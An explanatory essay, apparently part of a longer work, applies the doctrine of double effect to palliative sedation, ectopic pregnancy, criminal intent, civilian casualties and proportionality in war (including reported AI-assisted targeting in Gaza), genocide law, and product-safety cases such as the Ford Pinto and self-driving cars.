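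The current European guidance is the *Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation* (Surges, Brunsch and colleagues, 2024). A panel of experts, mostly European, voted on 42 statements in up to two rounds. In the second round, 88% accepted that sedation aims to relieve suffering that nothing else can relieve, "not to shorten life". About 84% accepted that doctors should decide about fluids independently of the decision to sedate, which was among the lower levels of agreement.

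The guidance also makes proportionality part of the definition of palliative sedation. This means giving the lowest dose that brings relief, trying light sedation before deep sedation except in emergencies, and waking the patient at intervals where possible. Deep sedation for moderate symptoms doesn't count as palliative sedation. Proportionality in this sense is closer to Aquinas's rule against using more force than necessary than to weighing good effects against bad ones. It also helps outsiders check a doctor's intention. A doctor who wants only relief has no reason to raise the dose once the patient is comfortable, so a chart showing that she did is evidence of another aim.

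Surges and colleagues set no limit on the patient's life expectancy. They require instead that the suffering be untreatable, the sedation proportionate and the decision about fluids separate. This is more flexible than the Swiss limit of a week, but more open to the objection about dehydration.

### Ectopic pregnancy

In an ectopic pregnancy the embryo implants outside the womb, usually in a fallopian tube. It has almost no chance of surviving, and if the tube bursts the woman may bleed to death. The three main treatments are removing the tube with the embryo inside it, opening the tube and taking out the embryo, and giving methotrexate, a drug that stops the embryo's cells from dividing.

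Catholic moralists have judged these treatments differently. In 1933 the American Jesuit T. Lincoln Bouscaren argued that a surgeon may remove the tube because it is damaged and dangerous, and that the embryo's death is then a side effect, as in the hysterectomy case. Many moralists accepted this but rejected the other two treatments as direct attacks on the embryo. The embryo dies whichever treatment the woman has, but losing the tube may make it harder for her to conceive again, so a doctor who follows the traditional view may harm the mother more without harming the embryo any less.

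Some Catholic writers have tried to extend the permission. The Dominican Albert Moraczewski defended methotrexate because it acts on the trophoblast, the outer layer of cells with which the embryo burrows into the tube and damages it. He argued that the doctor intends to stop the damage and foresees that the embryo will die. Critics answer that the trophoblast is part of the embryo, so the drug still attacks the embryo.

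Taking the embryo out of the tube is easier to defend. The surgeon needs to remove the embryo but doesn't need it to die, and she would move it to the womb if she could. By FitzPatrick's standard, its removal and its death might also be separate events, since it dies because it can't live outside the tube. But Quinn would say that the surgeon is deliberately removing it as an obstacle, which she isn't doing if she removes a diseased tube that happens to contain it. It's doubtful that this difference matters here, because the embryo can't survive in the tube. Removing it shortens its life by a few weeks at most, and leaving it there may kill the woman.

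A non-absolutist can say all this and let the doctor choose the safest treatment. An absolutist has to find a description of the treatment under which the doctor doesn't intend the death, and then show that the same kind of description wouldn't excuse abortions the absolutist wants to condemn.

### The Phoenix case

This problem led to a public dispute in Arizona. In November 2009 a 27-year-old woman who was eleven weeks pregnant came to St Joseph's, a Catholic hospital in Phoenix, with pulmonary hypertension, dangerously high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Pregnancy makes the heart work harder, and her doctors thought she would almost certainly die if the pregnancy continued. The fetus would have died with her. The hospital's ethics committee, which included Sister Margaret McBride, approved an abortion, and the woman survived.

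The committee relied on a directive of the American bishops that permits treatment for a serious illness even if it will result in the death of the unborn child. The bishop of Phoenix, Thomas Olmsted, replied that the doctors had killed the fetus to relieve its effect on her heart and lungs, and had not treated her illness. He announced that McBride had incurred excommunication, and in December 2010 he withdrew the hospital's Catholic status. The American bishops' committee on doctrine took the same view of the abortion in a statement that year, and contrasted such an abortion with the removal of a cancerous uterus.

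The hospital's parent company asked the theologian M. Therese Lysaught for an analysis, and she disagreed. She argued that the fetus was already dying and nobody could have saved it, so the doctors were not choosing between two lives. She classed their act as saving the mother, not as a direct abortion.

Her point about the choice is persuasive, but it doesn't obviously support her claim about intention, because a doctor can intend the death of someone who is about to die anyway. The strict account of intention could help her, since ending the pregnancy relieved the woman's heart, and the death as such did not. But that argument covers most abortions before viability, as the bishop could have pointed out. The simplest defence of the committee is Foot's point that a doctor shouldn't let both die when she could save one, but someone who accepts this has given up the absolute version of the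 doctrine, or at least made an exception to it.

### Foreseen death in criminal law

An English judge applied something like the doctrine in 1957, at the trial of John Bodkin Adams, an Eastbourne doctor accused of murdering an elderly patient with opiates. Mr Justice Devlin told the jury that the law has no special defence for doctors and that it is murder to cut a life short on purpose, even by weeks. But he also said that a doctor may do whatever is proper and necessary to relieve pain, "even if the measures he takes may incidentally shorten life". The jury acquitted Adams. In 1992, a jury convicted Nigel Cox of attempted murder after he injected a dying woman with potassium chloride. The injection could relieve her pain only by stopping her heart, so it was hard to say that he aimed at anything but her death.

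Devlin's direction is hard to reconcile with the law on oblique intention. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man had killed his baby son by throwing him across a room in a temper. The House of Lords held that a jury may find that a defendant intended death or serious injury if it was virtually certain to result from his actions and he knew this. Under that rule, a tactical bomber who is sure his bombs will kill the neighbours may be found to intend their deaths, just as the terror bomber does. The same applies to a doctor who gives a dose of morphine she is certain will kill.

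The law has a good reason to define intention more widely. If someone blows up an airliner in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo, it would be absurd to acquit him of murder because killing the passengers was not his aim. The doctrine also condemns him, but under the proportionality condition, since no insurance payment could justify the deaths. A jury that considers only his intention needs the wider definition to convict him.

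The doctor's lawyers could argue that *Woollin* allows a jury to find intention but does not require it to. They could also argue, as Devlin did, that as a matter of common sense the illness caused the death. Neither answer is entirely comfortable, because each lets the court avoid saying that she knowingly caused a death and was right to do so.

The Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2000, in the case of conjoined twins known as Jodie and Mary. Surgeons could save Jodie by separating them, but Mary, who depended on her sister's heart, would die at once. Two of the three judges thought that under *Woollin* the surgeons would intend Mary's death, though nobody wanted it. Lord Justice Ward said he could see how double effect worked when a doctor treats one patient's pain, but not when the side effect of curing one patient is the death of another. The court allowed the operation anyway, mainly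 because it was necessary to save Jodie. A defender of the doctrine would instead have called Mary's death a side effect and asked whether it was proportionate.

American law uses the narrower notion only in some areas. Under the Model Penal Code, which has influenced many states, killing someone knowingly is murder, as is killing on purpose. But the Supreme Court relied on the narrower notion in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997). Timothy Quill and others argued that New York treated patients unequally by letting some hasten death by refusing life support while forbidding others to get lethal drugs from a doctor. The Court unanimously upheld the ban. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a doctor who gives strong pain relief may intend only to ease pain, whereas one who assists a suicide must intend that the patient die. He defended terminal sedation in the same way. The decision allows states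 to rely on the distinction but doesn't require it, and several have since legalised assisted dying.

### Where doctors may intend death

Delaware's assisted dying law took effect in January 2026, and Illinois passed one in December 2025. Uruguay legalised euthanasia in October 2025. Also in 2025, France's National Assembly and Britain's House of Commons voted for bills to allow assisted dying, while Slovenian voters rejected a law that their parliament had passed. The Netherlands, Belgium, Canada, Spain and other countries already had such laws.

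When a patient qualifies under one of these laws, his doctor doesn't legally have to show that his death is a side effect. The doctrine can't justify what she does, because the lethal drug relieves his suffering only by killing him. Her justification is his request and the law's safeguards. Someone who thinks that death doesn't harm a patient who reasonably wants it will see no moral need to show that it is a side effect either. An absolutist will still object that legalizing intentional killing doesn't make it right.

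The distinction still matters legally for patients who don't qualify for assisted dying. American laws that allow it require the patient to be an adult who is able to decide, has a prognosis of six months or less, and takes the drug himself. A delirious man with three days to live doesn't qualify, and a doctor who deliberately injected him with a fatal dose would still be committing a crime. If she sedates him because nothing else relieves his distress, she still relies on the difference between accepting his death and causing it on purpose.

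Where doctors may perform euthanasia, the distinction also determines which rules they must follow. A Dutch doctor has to report euthanasia to a review committee, which checks that the patient made a voluntary and well-considered request. She doesn't have to report palliative sedation, because Dutch law treats it as normal medical practice. If she sedates a patient to end his life, she avoids that review, and the patient may never have asked to die. The Dutch doctors who admitted to such an intention are therefore a concern even for people who support euthanasia.

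## How is the doctrine used in war?

In 1956 the University of Oxford decided to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as American president. Anscombe opposed the degree, lost, and set out her reasons in a pamphlet, *Mr Truman's Degree*. The bombs had killed perhaps 200,000 people by the end of 1945, most of them civilians. Truman's defenders said that an invasion of Japan would have killed more. Anscombe was prepared to believe this, but she held that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. By "innocent" she meant people who are neither fighting nor supplying fighters with the means to fight. A farmer whose wheat feeds the army is innocent in this sense, even if he supports the war.

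She also questioned the comparison with an invasion, which was the alternative only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender despite signs that Japan wanted to negotiate. People who rule out less harmful options can't then defend their choice by saying they had none.

Anscombe thought pacifism had made war worse by teaching people to see no difference between killing the innocent and killing anyone at all. The doctrine let her keep that distinction. She wrote that attacking dockyards and munitions factories as carefully as you can will certainly kill some innocent people, but is not murder. She added that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder". Her example, from a Dutch correspondent's letter, was the British bombing of the sea dykes in Zeeland, which drowned civilians who had nowhere to go.

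The planning records make it hard to class the people of Hiroshima with the tactical bomber's victims, although Truman had called the city a military base and it did contain an army headquarters. In May 1945 the committee advising on the bomb favoured as a target a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses, and wanted to make a "profound psychological impression on as many of the inhabitants as possible". That plan depended on the inhabitants being there. In a later essay, *War and Murder*, Anscombe mentioned a Catholic boy whose schoolmaster had explained away the deaths in the two cities by calling the victims' presence there accidental. She thought this kind of excuse abused the doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a strict ban on terror bombing also condemns the Allies' incendiary raids on German and Japanese cities.

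### The legal tests

The main treaty on attacks that endanger civilians is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. The United States and Israel never ratified it, but many of its rules bind them as customary law. Article 51(2) forbids making civilians the object of attack, as well as violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among them. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected incidental civilian death, injury and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

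Both sides of that comparison are forecasts, so we judge the attack, as with Hurka's subjective proportionality, by what the attacker could reasonably expect.

Article 57 adds duties of precaution. Attackers must:

- do everything feasible to check that the target is military
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it
- call off the attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive
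- give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit
- where several targets offer a similar military advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least

The International Committee of the Red Cross lists similar duties as customary law. Its Rule 24 also requires the defending side to move its civilians away from military targets as far as feasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that philosophers who discuss the tactical bomber never mention a duty to warn or remove civilians, and concludes that double effect with proportionality can't be enough to permit his raid. A defender of double effect can say that the minimisation condition already includes warnings. But the usual story of the two pilots leaves that condition out, and has probably made tactical bombing look easier to justify than it is.

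The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, has a narrower test than the Protocol. A person commits a war crime by launching an attack knowing that it will cause incidental civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". Suppose some reasonable commanders would accept at most five civilian deaths to destroy a bridge, and others up to fifteen. A raid expected to kill twenty would breach the Protocol, but a court might hesitate to call the harm *clearly* excessive, though it would not hesitate if two hundred deaths were expected. This crime applies only in wars between states.

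### Where the law and the doctrine part

The doctrine was meant for people with good intentions, but the law applies to them as strictly as to anyone else. An officer who aims only at an arms depot and hopes no civilians are nearby still breaks the law if she could easily have warned them and didn't.

The war crime of attacking civilians also covers some harm that the doctrine may not count as intended. *Genocide and Intent to Kill Revisited* (Just Security, 2026), by the legal scholar Adil Haque, discusses the case of Galić, a Bosnian Serb commander at the siege of Sarajevo. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime. That included gunners who shelled residential areas at random with inaccurate weapons, and snipers who fired without caring whether their target was a civilian. On Duff's failure test, such a sniper may not intend to shoot a civilian,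 since he would be just as satisfied to hit a soldier. The doctrine would still condemn him for imposing a risk he couldn't justify, but under the tribunal's ruling he is guilty of the same crime as someone who aims at civilians.

Under the law of war, a pilot who bombs a munitions plant and privately hopes that the neighbours will die does not commit a war crime if the plant is a real target, the harm is not excessive and he has taken the required precautions. This is close to what Thomson and Scanlon say about permissibility. The ban on terror attacks fits the doctrine better, since it depends on the attacker's purpose, though only on his *primary* one.

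The law bans attacks on civilians absolutely, even in a military emergency. Walzer was slightly less strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he argued that Britain might have been justified in bombing German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed close and it had no other way to strike back, a situation he called a supreme emergency. Most of the bombing came after that danger had receded, and he condemned it. In the earlier inequality, his view makes *k* for harm used as a means enormous but finite. The obvious worry about this exception is that governments at war tend to think their own emergencies qualify.

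### What counts as military advantage

Military advantage is not the same as a good effect. The Red Cross's official commentary on the Protocol excludes advantages that are barely perceptible or would appear only in the long term. Scanlon noted that frightening civilians doesn't count as a military advantage either.

When they ratified the Protocol, Britain, Germany and several other states declared that they would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not part by part. This matters when an army bombs one stretch of coast to make the enemy expect a landing there, as the Allies did before D-Day. Destroying the bridges there may have no military value apart from the deception, which may decide the campaign. But a commander can make almost any raid look valuable by describing a large enough operation around it.

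The doctrine weighs a harm against a good end, but Hurka and McMahan argue that destroying an enemy depot is only as good as the victory it helps bring about. On Hurka's view, the value of a military advantage therefore depends on the war's just cause. Destroying the same depot could justify more civilian deaths in a war to stop a genocide than in a war over an uninhabited island. McMahan goes further in *Killing in War* (2009), arguing that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause can rarely satisfy the proportionality condition. If their side ought to lose, hastening its victory is not a benefit that could offset civilian deaths.

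This seems right as an account of the doctrine, but it would not work as law. Almost every government believes its cause is just, so each side would allow itself the wider permission. Soldiers whom the law already condemned for fighting would also have less reason to spare anyone. McMahan accepts for such reasons that the law should treat both sides alike, but he denies that morality does. So an invader who obeys the Protocol may commit no war crime and still kill people without justification. The legal test weighs the civilian deaths he causes against his side's military advantage, which may have no moral value.

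### How much risk must soldiers take?

Walzer argued that soldiers must accept risk to spare civilians. His example was the Allied effort to destroy a heavy-water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, which the Allies feared would help Germany build an atomic bomb. They could have bombed the plant, but first sent commandos to reduce the danger to Norwegian civilians. The first attempt failed and 34 soldiers died. The second succeeded. When the plant resumed production, American bombers attacked it and killed 22 civilians.

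Walzer admired the decision to send commandos, although more people died in the raids than in the bombing. Nobody could have known that beforehand, but the comparison still shows that his view rests on civilians' rights rather than on reducing the total number of deaths.

Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, rejected Walzer's demand in *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005). They ranked a state's duty to protect its own civilians first, then uninvolved foreigners under its effective control, then its soldiers, then uninvolved foreigners outside its effective control. Their main argument was that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that his state needs a compelling reason to risk his life. They didn't think protecting terrorists' neighbours was reason enough, because the terrorists were responsible for endangering them by choosing to live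 and fight there.

Avishai Margalit and Walzer replied in *Israel: Civilians and Combatants* (2009) with a thought experiment. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, captures Manara, a kibbutz near Israel's northern border, and fights from inside it. The civilians trapped there might be Israelis, foreign volunteers who sympathise with Israel, foreign protesters, or villagers brought over from Lebanon. Margalit and Walzer thought the Israeli army should take the same risks to avoid killing them in every case. They asked each side to fight among foreign civilians "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants".

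Kasher and Yadlin are surely right that a state may care more about its own people, but such partiality mainly concerns whom we *help*. A father may pull his own child out of a river before a stranger's, but he may not throw the stranger's child in to save his own. If an army destroys a house because searching it would be dangerous, it protects its soldiers by killing the people inside. This is hard to justify because, as Foot points out, the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to aid. The enemy's conduct doesn't remove the duty either, at least in law, because Article 51(8) of the Protocol still requires an attacker to take precautions when the enemy hides behind civilians.

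The Manara test may require too much, though. An army might take extraordinary risks for its own trapped citizens partly because it has a duty to rescue them, which it doesn't have to other countries' citizens. A fair test would separate the risk soldiers would take to rescue fellow citizens from the risk they would take merely to avoid killing them. Margalit and Walzer didn't specify how much risk soldiers must accept, and neither does the law, which requires only "feasible" precautions and doesn't settle how much danger to the attacker's own troops makes a precaution unfeasible.

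### Do experts agree about what is excessive?

The Protocol doesn't specify how to weigh destroying a headquarters against killing a family. Lawyers usually answer that a reasonable commander can tell when harm is excessive. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would give military advantage and civilian harm the same relative value, but it thought reasonable commanders would agree in many cases.

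The philosopher Daniel Statman, the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested judgments of proportionality in war in *Unreliable Protection* (2020). According to the Israel Democracy Institute, they surveyed 289 academic experts in law and the morality of war, from 11 countries, as well as 234 military officers and a group of laypeople. They assessed reliability by whether people's answers converged, responded to factors that ought to matter, and resisted bias.

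The experts and officers, unlike the laypeople, responded well to relevant factors, but they disagreed with one another. In a follow-up paper, *In Bello Proportionality*, Statman and two colleagues concluded that experts disagree so widely about how many civilians it is permissible to kill in an attack that they can hardly offer practical guidance.

These findings are compatible. Suppose one officer would accept two civilian deaths to destroy a command post and four to destroy one twice as valuable, while another would accept twenty and forty. Both respond sensibly to the value of the target, but their values of *k* differ by a factor of ten. Training people to consider the right factors won't remove this kind of disagreement.

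Despite their disagreement, both officers would find a raid that killed two hundred people for either command post excessive, so the rule still excludes some attacks. This is a reason for the Rome Statute to punish only clear excess. But the chances that civilians near the smaller post will be lawfully killed depend on which officer is on duty. The follow-up paper proposes thinking about proportionality in terms of virtue ethics, which would presumably ask whether a commander decides as a decent and conscientious one would. That may be good advice to commanders, but two conscientious commanders' standards can still differ tenfold. Outsiders can more easily check whether a commander gave a warning, chose the smaller bomb or waited for the street to clear.

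### Casualty limits set in advance

Armies sometimes deal with the disagreement by setting a threshold for expected civilian deaths. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The *New York Times* reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he approved them all. This may mean that the review was a formality, or that commanders sent up only the strikes they could defend. The threshold triggered a further decision, but someone still had to judge that the deaths expected from a strike below it were worth it.

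A limit on civilian deaths can also work as a standing permission to kill up to that number. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described an AI system, Lavender, that had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said that in the war's first weeks the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant on the list, and more than 100 for a few senior commanders. Officers spent about 20 seconds confirming each target, mostly by checking that it was a man, although the army's sample had suggested that around one in ten identifications was wrong. The army often struck men at home because they were easier to find there. Software estimated how many people were in a house from the number who lived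 there before the war and the share of the neighbourhood that had left.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that analysts use to cross-check intelligence. It said its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for every target, and it denied having a policy of killing people in their homes. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on the day of the Hamas attack had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, and that earlier limits had usually been much lower. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said its methods remained lawful.

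Outsiders find it hard to judge individual strikes in such a war. Kasher (2009), in *Operation Cast Lead and the Ethics of Just War*, dismissed most criticism of an earlier Israeli campaign in Gaza because the critics lacked a full account of the facts. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, reports that some experts were similarly cautious about the later war, since nobody had seriously investigated on the ground. But he thought the strike on the Jabalia refugee camp in October 2023 showed that Israel tolerated several times as many civilian casualties as the United States had in its war against the Islamic State. We can learn something about an army's standards from its general limit on civilian casualties, if we know it, even when the facts of each strike are in dispute.

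There is a reasonable case for the limits. Someone senior can set them away from the pressure of the moment, weighing the typical value of a target against the typical harm. The limits will then stop an exhausted or vengeful officer from accepting fifty deaths where others would accept five. This consistency has some value, given how widely the experts in the experiment disagreed.

This defence works only if the number is a ceiling and someone still judges each attack below it. A fixed number is the same for a junior militant about to fire a rocket as for one who hasn't fought for a month. It also leaves out the minimisation condition. If fourteen civilians are in the house now and none will be there in the morning, a limit of fifteen allows the strike tonight, while Article 57 requires the officer to wait if she feasibly can. A limit that looks tolerable for one strike can also permit an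 appalling total over many, and errors in identification make it worse. In a hundred strikes with a limit of fifteen and one mistake in ten, the army could kill up to 1,500 civilians, plus ten people it had wrongly marked, to kill ninety militants. Most strikes would presumably kill fewer civilians than the limit allows.

If the officers' accounts are accurate, the doctrine's ban on *intended* harm does not cover the families' deaths, because those deaths contributed nothing to the plan and the army would have been content to find each man alone. The deaths would then have none of Bratman's three marks of intention. The objection has to be that nobody properly considered whether these particular deaths were justified or avoidable. Anscombe's remark about unscrupulousness applies quite directly to that charge. The military's answer, if true, meets it, so much of the dispute is about whether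 the individual assessments took place and were more than nominal.

### Foreseen deaths and the law of genocide

Genocide law separates two intentions that people often confuse when they argue about bombers. To commit genocide by killing, a person must intend to kill and also intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Haque argues that courts have read the intent to kill broadly, to include aiming at death, knowing that death will follow in the ordinary course of events, and consciously disregarding a serious risk of death. The intent to destroy the group is much narrower.

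In a 2015 case between Croatia and Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that deaths from an attack did not count as killings under the Genocide Convention if the attack was "exclusively directed at military targets" and did not deliberately cause civilian casualties. Judge Donoghue disagreed, because some of those deaths could still be intentional. Haque thinks the Court had in mind only attacks that fully complied with humanitarian law, such as accurately aimed shelling that unexpectedly went astray.

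The philosophers' tactical bomber obeys the law and is certain that civilians will die. On Donoghue's approach, he may count as killing intentionally, but he doesn't commit genocide, because he doesn't aim to destroy a group. Haque also describes an alternative on which the bomber lacks the intent to kill unless he shows indifference to civilian life, for example by skipping precautions or accepting excessive deaths. This would avoid labelling lawful attackers intentional killers. But it makes the bomber's intent depend on whether his act was justified, much as Knauer's account does, and Donoghue's approach avoids this.

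In November 2026 the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) reports. The case, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), was about the Myanmar army's operations against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Marko Milanovic explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) that the Court also clarified its earlier position. A killing can count towards genocide even if it was lawful under humanitarian law, although an army's compliance with that law may be evidence of its intentions.

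The judgment does little to settle when a foreseen death counts as intended, because the soldiers already had most of their victims in their power. No one could plausibly call those deaths side effects of attacks on military targets. The question will matter more in South Africa's case against Israel, since hostilities caused most of the deaths in Gaza. Lizaveta Tarasevich notes in *Awful but Lawful?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that Israel has argued in its defence that it complies with humanitarian law.

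Excessive harm can still be evidence of a hidden aim, as a needlessly large dose of morphine can. In the Croatian case, the Court counted allegations of casualties far beyond military necessity among the most important signs of genocidal intent. But another explanation for the deaths does not necessarily clear the accused. According to Klamberg's *The Only Reasonable Inference* (2026), the judges in the Myanmar case agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but that it need not be the only intent. The doctrine supports the second point, because it holds that people intend their means as well as their ends. Someone who destroys part of a people in order to drive out the rest intends the destruction as well as the expulsion.

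## May engineers build what they know will harm some people?

The engineers who design a popular car know that some people will die in it, but not who or where, whereas a pilot who bombs a munitions plant may be able to see the houses he is putting at risk. The engineers' plan doesn't need those deaths and would go better without them, so on Duff's failure test the deaths are side effects. The traditional conditions about intention therefore rule out very little in engineering. Whether a design is permissible depends almost entirely on whether the good the product does is worth the harm, and on whether the engineers looked hard enough for a safer design.

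The risk is also spread across many people. If a weakness in the fuel system will kill 180 people among the users of 12.5 million vehicles, each vehicle carries about a one-in-70,000 risk of a death. No payment would persuade most people to stand on the side track, but people often accept small risks for money and convenience. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $900 to remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and American regulators use a figure of about that size to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. They base it mostly on the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs.

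The $9 million figure is a price for small risks, and nobody in that group has agreed to die for that sum. It makes most sense when the people who bear a risk also get something in return. A buyer may reasonably choose a slightly less safe car to save money, but a pedestrian hit by that car gets none of the savings.

Many people also share the decision. One engineer places the fuel tank, another works to a weight limit, and a manager sets the price and launch date. The doctrine's usual examples have a single agent who both foresees the harm and chooses to accept it, but here it can be hard to find anyone who did both.

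### Eleven dollars a vehicle

The best-known case is the Ford Pinto, a small car launched in 1970 with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could rupture it. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* accused Ford of knowingly selling a firetrap, and made famous a memorandum in which Ford's analysts had compared the cost of preventing fuel fires with the value of preventing them:

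| Item | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | about $49.5 million |
| Cost of modifying vehicles | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

Ford wrote the memorandum behind the Pinto story in 1973 for the American road-safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks. It analysed fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered vehicles from every manufacturer. Its figure of $200,000 per death was the regulator's own estimate of the cost to society, not a forecast of legal damages. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz made these points in a 1991 article, on which *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) relies heavily. He was correcting the popular story that Ford had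 calculated it would be cheaper to pay off the families of burned Pinto drivers than to fix the car. That story still circulates, for example in a book review from the Cato Institute.

So the memorandum doesn't show Ford trading its customers' lives against its legal bills, but it does contain an argument about proportionality, which is weak even on Ford's own figures. The change would have cost about $690,000 for each death avoided, after subtracting the value of the injuries and vehicle losses it would also have prevented. A value of $9 million per life today is roughly $1.7 million in 1973 money, which would make the benefits more than twice the cost. Even half that value, to allow for people's lower incomes at the time, would have justified the change.

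The number of deaths was much less certain than the table suggests. HSRI, a road-safety research institute, estimated that 180 to 260 deaths a year would be avoidable if every American vehicle met the stricter fuel standard. In 1983 the regulator, NHTSA, credited the standard with saving 400 lives a year. NHTSA later found that there were fewer fires but no effect on deaths, and noted that crash records can't separate deaths by fire from deaths by impact. It reported that a further tightening in 2003 cut fires after crashes by 50 to 60 percent. So even after a product has harmed people, we may not know how many there were, let alone who they were.

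*Polishing up the Pinto* reports that the Ford Pinto had 7.0 fatal crashes with fire a year for every million cars on the road, against 7.3 for small cars in general and 6.8 for all cars. Its overall death rate was slightly lower than the average for its class. But in rear-end crashes with fire, the kind critics complained about, its rate was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars. That comparison is not very reliable, because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no rear fuel tank, and Pintos that Ford had already repaired.

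The minimisation condition is harder for Ford to meet. When it recalled 1.4 million cars in 1978, it fitted a longer filler pipe, a better seal and a plastic shield for the tank. The rival Chevrolet Vega had passed leak tests that the Pinto failed. At Ford's criminal trial in Indiana, which ended in an acquittal, a prosecution witness admitted that the bumpers on the Pinto and its rivals "were all bad". Having equally careless competitors is some excuse for a company that has to compete on price, but it doesn't show that the company looked for less harmful options.

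### Companies that avoid finding out

Many people think Ford's offence was the calculation itself. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, people considered versions of a car accident and decided whether to punish the manufacturer. Companies that had done a sound cost-benefit analysis were no less likely to face punitive damages. Those that put a higher value on life, as government agencies do, received larger penalties, because that value gave people a starting point for the award.

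Bratman's tactical bomber weighs the deaths he foresees, as the proportionality condition requires, without intending them. A company can likewise count deaths in advance without choosing them, though the punishers may have felt otherwise. A company that goes to court with no analysis may have thought less about its customers' lives than one that put a monetary value on them.

General Motors shows what can happen when a company avoids discussing the harm its products may do. It sold cars with an ignition switch that could turn the engine off while the car was moving. The company told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety". According to an internal investigation, people in meetings would give the "GM nod", agreeing to a safety measure that nobody intended to carry out. They also used the "GM salute", crossing their arms and pointing at their neighbours to show that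 somebody else was responsible. In 2007 the company guessed that a recall would cost $100 million, but nobody seems to have estimated how many lives it would save. GM first attributed 13 deaths to the switch, and the count later rose to 124. At $9 million per life, preventing 124 deaths would have been worth about eleven times the guessed cost of the recall.

A company organised like this could say that it never foresaw the harm. Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen (2004), in *Responsibility in world business*, try to prevent that excuse by holding companies responsible for side effects they should have foreseen as well as those they did. They revise the doctrine for business, assuming that the company has a legitimate aim and uses legitimate means, and add five requirements:

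1. The company consults the people affected and assesses the risks, both before and during the work.
2. It does not use the harmful side effects as a means to its aim.
3. The harm is proportionate to the aim.
4. The company takes active steps to prevent or reduce the harm.
5. It could not achieve the aim with less harm.

The fourth requirement applies even if the steps are costly, and other good works don't replace it, so a company that pollutes a river can't meet it by building a hospital. Walzer makes the same demand of soldiers, except that they must accept physical risk rather than financial cost. The requirement seems right because someone who profits from an activity has less reason to complain about the cost of making it safer than someone who gets nothing from it.

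Other parts of the revision are too strict if taken literally. A car that could not exceed 20 miles an hour would still carry people and cause far fewer deaths, so no carmaker would meet the fifth requirement unless "the aim" included speed. Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen also want a company to be able to justify the harm to those affected, and they think job losses may pass this test but letting people die does not. Yet most of us accept roads and cars that we know will kill thousands of people. The test is more plausible if the company has to justify to each person the *risk* that person faces. Patricia Werhane, in the same book, adds that a company often can't tell beforehand whether an investment abroad will do more good than harm, and that staying away carries moral risks too. That is a good reason to keep consulting people after the work has begun.

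The consultation requirement needs some adapting for products, because nobody knows in advance who the victims of a fuel tank will be. But a carmaker can consult cyclists, parents and the other groups from which the victims will come. This would at least have made it harder for people at a General Motors meeting to agree to a plan and then not act on it.

### Choosing a crash in advance

Self-driving cars bring the doctrine's distinction back into engineering, because someone has to decide beforehand what the car will do when it can't avoid hitting a person. Nyholm (2018) explains in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* that this decision is unavoidable because heavy cars at speed can't always stop in time, and a human passenger would usually react too slowly to take over. Suppose an obstacle falls in front of a car carrying five people, and the car can save them only by swerving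 into one pedestrian. A human driver would have a fraction of a second to react, but the programmer can think about the case for months, and she knows that if the company sells enough cars, somebody will eventually die because of her rule.

This makes her more answerable for the death than a startled driver would be, but it doesn't mean that she intends it. Her rule tells the car to take the path on which it will hit fewest people. If the pedestrian had gone home, the rule would work even better. She doesn't have to find ways of hitting him, and a better set of brakes that made the rule unnecessary would delight her. In practice a program like this would give each possible path a penalty for every person on it, so it would steer away from everyone, and only more strongly from five people than from one. (A later section discusses whether the car itself has intentions.)

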